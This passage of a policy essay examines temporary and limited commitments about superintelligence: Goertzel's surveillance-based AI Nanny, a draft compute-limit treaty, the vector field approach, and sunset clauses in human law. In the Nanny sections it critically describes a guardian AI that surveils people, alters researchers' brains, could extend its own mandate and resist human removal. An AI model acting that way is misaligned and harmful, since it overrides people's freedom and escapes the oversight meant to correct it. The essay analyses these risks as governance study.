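In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought worries that people could sell their claims on the future in the same way. Such a sale would be harder to recover from than a bad deal is today, because people might no longer be able to earn the money back by working.

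One remedy is to let people cancel a deal that was plainly foolish when they made it. They could agree in advance to have a future AI model judge whether it was. But a winner who wants to keep everything would also have a strong reason to claim that the deal was foolish, and many AI lawyers to argue the case. Making mistaken deals easier to cancel therefore weakens the protection they give to whoever loses.

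The terms of a treaty can also reduce the risk. Negotiators who gave one country the Moon and the other the asteroids would have to guess what each was worth, much as the Spanish and Portuguese did. They wouldn't have to guess if they gave each country half of whatever anyone found. But the treaty would still fix who the two owners were, which could look very odd in a century if neither country existed or most people were digital.

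Forethought also suggests limiting how much anyone can promise, perhaps to 10 per cent of their eventual share. The two square-root countries could agree only that the winner will leave the loser a tenth of everything. Each then has an even chance of getting 90 per cent or 10 per cent, which is worth 0.63. This agreement achieves nearly two thirds of the gain from an equal split. It would also be much easier to enforce, because the winner would lose only about 0.05 in value by keeping the promise, instead of 0.29.

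## Temporary, conditional and minimal commitments

A promise to leave a rival a tenth of everything is easier to keep than a promise to leave it half. People have also proposed limiting commitments about superintelligence by making them end after a time, apply only when something measurable happens, or cover only what almost everyone would want.

### A guardian that is supposed to leave

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, described two ways to approach a singularity. He tentatively preferred building an AI that values happiness, growth and choice, and letting it improve itself without limit. The alternative was to build a limited AI, the Singularity Steward, to stop anyone from starting a singularity until people understood how to do it well.

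The steward was his fallback. He wanted researchers to experiment first with AI less capable than humans and tell the public what they found. If self-improving AI looked likely to become a megalomaniac, people should build the steward. If the danger seemed acceptable compared with other dangers, they should develop self-improving AI without one.

The steward would be slightly smarter than humans, and it would not improve itself unless something like an alien invasion forced it to. It would search surveillance data for people plotting against the established order or working towards dangerous technology. With the help of human scientists, it might learn to scan everyone's brain in real time and prevent thoughts of murder, or of building self-improving AI or a rival to the steward. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers. Otherwise it could leave people alone,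 and Goertzel imagined them living without poverty in small city-states, each with its own way of life. He admitted the idea didn't appeal to him much.

The steward and some chosen scientists would meanwhile study the forbidden technologies, very slowly. The steward's hard-wired code would allow a move towards a singularity only if both the steward and the "vast majority" of people agreed.

This condition conflicts with the steward's goal. Goertzel wanted it to keep itself and humanity as much the same as possible, and a singularity would change both more than anything else could. A steward that judged the proposal by its own goal would always vote no. The programmers could make an exception for changes that are safe and that people really want. But they would have to define those changes, which the steward was supposed to give them time to work out.

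The human vote would have problems too. If the steward prevented most people from even thinking about self-improving AI, only its chosen scientists could find out whether such an AI would be safe. Everyone else would have to vote on evidence from the steward and its colleagues.

Goertzel later called his guardian the AI Nanny. His 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* describes it as a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers, designed either to delay a singularity until people understand it better or to prevent one for ever. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, it would reinterpret its goals when humans prompted it to, prevent any technology that would hinder it, and yield control to another AI at a predetermined time. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* adds that it could instead step down when certain conditions were met.

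With a fixed date, the Nanny doesn't decide whether to leave. But somebody has to choose the date without knowing how long the research will take. Suppose each decade of work has a 10 per cent chance of showing how to build a safe successor. If the Nanny must leave after fifty years, there is only a 41 per cent chance that a safe successor will be ready. After two hundred years the chance is 88 per cent, but people will probably have lived under the Nanny for much longer than they needed to. Letting the Nanny leave as soon as a safe successor is ready avoids this problem, but then somebody has to judge when that is.

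People also need a way to remove the Nanny. Rost argues that human institutions must be able to override such an authority with the abilities they have. Goertzel's 2004 version came closer to this standard, because he thought it natural for the steward to depend on humans for its survival. If humans ran its power stations, they could threaten to cut its power. The Nanny described in the Alignment Forum entry controls humanity's robots, which would make that threat much weaker.

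Goertzel thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that had to keep its values while repeatedly rewriting itself. But Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested, according to GreaterWrong's entry, that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a benevolent superintelligence. Goertzel is right that a Nanny avoids one serious problem by not rewriting itself, but its programmers would still have to tell it which research is dangerous. He listed mathematics among the subjects that people could pursue freely under a Nanny, yet a better method of training AI is largely mathematics. The Nanny might therefore have to ban a good deal of mathematics or else fail at its main task. It would also need enough power to stop every laboratory on Earth, so its failure could be nearly as bad as a Sysop's.

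His own main worry was political. He expected some power bloc to build the steward to serve its own interests, and he hoped a small group with good intentions might do it instead. By 2012 he seems to have trusted such groups less. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) expressed "strong skepticism about self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are saints.

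A temporary guardian lets people remain ignorant for a while about what a good singularity would be like. But they need to know beforehand that the guardian will do its job and then leave, and they would be relying on an untested AI for both.

### Stopping at a number

Governments could do part of the guardian's job themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once promoted the Sysop Scenario, have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, possibly for decades.

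Nobody can reliably tell in advance how dangerous an AI system will be, and waiting until it has been trained may be too late. Scher and colleagues therefore use the amount of computation that goes into training as a proxy for danger. Under their treaty, developers could freely train any system that takes fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> they would need approval and monitoring, and above 10<sup>24</sup> the treaty would forbid training. Some existing systems exceed that upper limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

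Inspectors would enforce these limits by keeping track of chips. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running constantly at full speed, they would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a secret project would need far more of them to make rapid progress.

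However, the same number of operations produces a better system every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in four years the sixteen chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

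The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms and limit larger training runs to approved methods. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because otherwise even home computers might eventually become dangerous, and nobody should want governments to monitor those.

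Goertzel and Pitt thought that any ban on AGI would fail. Before an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinces everyone that human-level AI is near, governments wouldn't be able to separate dangerous research from useful products. Goertzel and Pitt asked how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before it became illegal. Afterwards, the benefits would be so obvious that not every country would give them up. They also thought that monitoring would be nearly impossible, because countries can detect each other's nuclear tests from far away but not each other's AI research. A ban that failed might be worse than none, since it would leave the work to countries that cared less about safety.

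Some of these objections are weaker now. Advanced AI depends on thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a small city. A limit on computation also means governments don't have to decide which chatbots are too intelligent. But if somebody found a way to build superintelligence with few chips, the objections would be as strong as they were in 2012, and Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would then be very hard to enforce. They also warn that limits on training won't be enough if people have already trained a dangerous system, or one that can do much of AI research. Governments would then have to control how people use existing systems. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is done by AI suggest that systems able to do much of AI research may not be far off.

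It is much harder to say when the restrictions should end. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including a research field with years of success at making AI safe, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. None of these is a number that an inspector could check. The United States and China would both have to agree to relax the rules. If each independently had a 60 per cent chance of being satisfied with the evidence, there would be a 36 per cent chance that both were. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful countries might join the council that decides. If it had five members and all had to agree, the chance would be 8 per cent.

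A country could leave the treaty after giving twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large collections of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. The remaining members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, so leaving would not release it from the treaty's main rule. A halt meant to last only until AI is safe could last indefinitely, because either of the two leading members could refuse to end it.

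Scher and colleagues also sketch six stages by which countries might get there, which they present as a hypothetical scenario:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to attack power grids, hospitals and similar targets with AI.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, tell each other each year about their most important systems, and give notice of large training runs.
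3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. The world works on making superintelligence safe, and on related problems such as unemployment and concentration of power.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

Moving from one stage to the next depends on political will, and no measurement would force the move. The last stage takes up a single sentence. The treaty governs the approach to a singularity but contains no plan for the world afterwards, including for who would control the superintelligence or whether it should act as a Sysop.

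This division of labour is sensible because people can agree to stop before a danger without agreeing on what should come afterwards. The treaty can work even if nobody knows when AI will become dangerous or what an ideal future looks like. But it depends on the amount of computation remaining a good indicator of danger, and on governments recognising when the danger has passed.

### What people with different values would all want

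Anyone who drafts a plan for stage six will face disagreement about what is good. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn suggest a way to make progress without settling it, which they call the *vector field* approach. As Rost describes it, they ask in which direction the special features of a world with superintelligence would push policy, whatever values someone starts with. A vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, as a wind map does. Here each point is a political position, and the arrow shows how someone who holds it should change their policies because of superintelligence.

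One policy they recommend is giving everyone alive some share of the benefits, for two reasons. People everywhere would be exposed to the risks of superintelligence, including people with no say in building it, so they have a claim to compensation. Superintelligence might also create so much wealth that a generous share would cost the givers almost nothing.

Suppose that guaranteeing everyone on Earth a comfortable life would cost half the income of the country that builds superintelligence. A nationalist there would give foreigners at most 0.1 per cent of that income, a moderate 1 per cent and an egalitarian 60 per cent, so only the egalitarian would support the guarantee today. If the country's income grew a thousandfold and the cost stayed the same, the guarantee would take 0.05 per cent of it. All three would then support it without changing their values, though they might still disagree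 bitterly about the other 99.95 per cent.

A designer could commit to this guarantee now without knowing who will be in power. But someone who places no value on foreigners' welfare and doesn't think they deserve compensation has no reason to support it. The result also depends on forecasts. If digital minds counted as people and there were a thousand times as many to provide for, the guarantee would again take up half of everything, and only the egalitarian would support it.

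People also can't tell from an arrow's direction how far to go. Rost notes that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn don't say what conditions a system of government must meet. They give people a reason to share more widely than they do now, but a treaty needs an amount, a list of recipients and somebody to enforce it. Their method copes well with disagreement about values but requires some agreement about how rich the world will be and who will live in it.

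### Preparing to regulate

An even smaller commitment is to build institutions that could make good rules later. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose this in their essay *Radical Optionality* (20 April 2026). They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while greatly improving their ability to regulate if it becomes clear that they must.

They assume that AI might cause a change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that governments will have to oversee it somehow because it will have military uses, and that building the institutions to do so will take years.

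Winter and Bullock recommend that companies report on their most advanced systems, that the law protect employees who warn the government of dangers, and that officials learn to test systems before release. They also want legal definitions that officials can update without a new law. These measures let a government start preparing before a clear warning arrives. If hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes three years, and the warning comes one year before a rule is needed, a government that waits for the warning will be two years late.

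The proposal is "radical" because it calls for almost unlimited public spending. The argument for it is that a measure can be worthwhile even if it has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. For example, a $10 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of helping is worth its cost if the help would be worth more than $200 billion, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual world output.

That reasoning works only if the programme is unlikely to do harm. If it also had a 5 per cent chance of doing an equal amount of damage, it would be worth nothing on average, however large the stakes. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but they say the costs would fall almost entirely on taxpayers. A government with detailed knowledge of every advanced AI system and flexible powers over the companies that build them would be better able to prevent a disaster, but also better able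 to use AI to seize complete control of the country. Winter and Bullock argue that systems of regulation are hard to change once they exist, which presumably applies to the institutions they want to create.

Winter and Bullock object to detailed rules made in advance because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the United States passed the Audio Home Recording Act, a law about home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. This is a fair warning, though one example can't show how often such laws fail. Winter and Bullock also accept that at some point a dangerous technology plainly needs regulation, since hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

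Scher and colleagues, like Winter and Bullock, think nobody can tell when AI will become dangerous, but they conclude that development should stop well before it might. Winter and Bullock want to leave companies free until the danger is clearer. They reject a treaty against advanced AI, partly because authoritarian countries would probably carry on anyway and partly because powerful AI might itself prevent a war or a pandemic. The choice between these positions depends largely on whether there will be a clear warning while people can still act on it. A well-prepared regulator won't be much use if the first unmistakable sign of danger is that nobody can switch a system off.

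But the two sides agree on a surprising amount of what to do now. Scher and colleagues' own list of immediate steps includes government testing of AI systems, confidential reports from companies, and more people with the skills to judge the risks. Winter and Bullock argue that even people who want much stricter rules should support their proposals in the meantime. That seems right, and it is close to the aim of the vector field approach, since people who disagree about the destination would all take the same first steps. Preparation makes sense even for people who don't know which rules will be necessary. However, it depends on a warning coming early enough and on a government using its new powers well.

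### How human laws end or change

Legislators limited their own commitments long before anyone worried about AI. They often give a law a *sunset clause*, which ends it on a certain date unless they renew it. Most constitutions also have an amendment rule, which sets out how people can change them.

The difference matters most when people are divided. Suppose 60 per cent of legislators want to repeal a law. If repeal takes two thirds of the votes, the law stays. If the law has a sunset clause and renewal takes half the votes, it expires, because only 40 per cent want to keep it. A sunset clause can therefore remove a bad law that has too few opponents to repeal it.

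A time limit works only if the people who benefit from the law don't control its renewal. In 1798 the American Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about the government, and President John Adams's supporters used it against newspapers that opposed him. The act was due to expire on 3 March 1801, the day before the next president took office. Adams lost the election, and the act expired. The German parliament's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, also had a time limit, of four years. By 1937 his party was the only legal one, and parliament renewed the act that year and again in 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943. A Nanny with a fifty-year mandate would be able to extend it in the same way if it controlled the police and the flow of information.

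Treaties can also last for more or less time than planned. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial twenty-five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles had no end date, but the United States withdrew from it in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

People can write amendment rules without knowing which parts of a constitution will turn out to be wrong, but they have to decide how hard it should be to change anything. Amending the American constitution requires the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so the thirteen smallest, with under 5 per cent of the population, could block a change that everyone else wanted. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, the United States and China could change the terms for every member by agreeing between themselves, but if either refused,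 the rest of the world couldn't change them at all.

Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. The 1982 constitution of Honduras limited presidents to a single term and prohibited any amendment to that limit. Officials who proposed changing it were to lose their posts. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya after he tried to hold a vote on whether to write a new constitution, which his opponents saw as an attempt to stay in power. In 2015 the supreme court decided that the limit violated politicians' rights and could not be applied, even though the clause had never been amended. President Juan Orlando Hernández ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

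An AI enforcer would have kept Hernández from running, which many Hondurans would have welcomed. But some unamendable clauses have been much worse. The American constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and another article protected that clause from amendment until the same year. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day the constitution allowed, but traders brought in tens of thousands of enslaved people in the last few years before then.

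If an AI enforcer stopped people from getting around a clause the way the Honduran court did, the amendment rule might be the only way left to correct a mistake. Its drafters would then need to be much more careful about who can use it and how many of them must agree.

A sunset clause removes a forgotten mistake automatically, but whether it is safer depends on what happens after the law ends. When the Sedition Act expired, Congress could have passed another one if it had regretted the change. If a halt on superintelligence expired because two governments missed a deadline, a company could build a superintelligence before they met again, and they might have no way to undo it. So the draft treaty has no end date, and only its emergency limits lapse by themselves.
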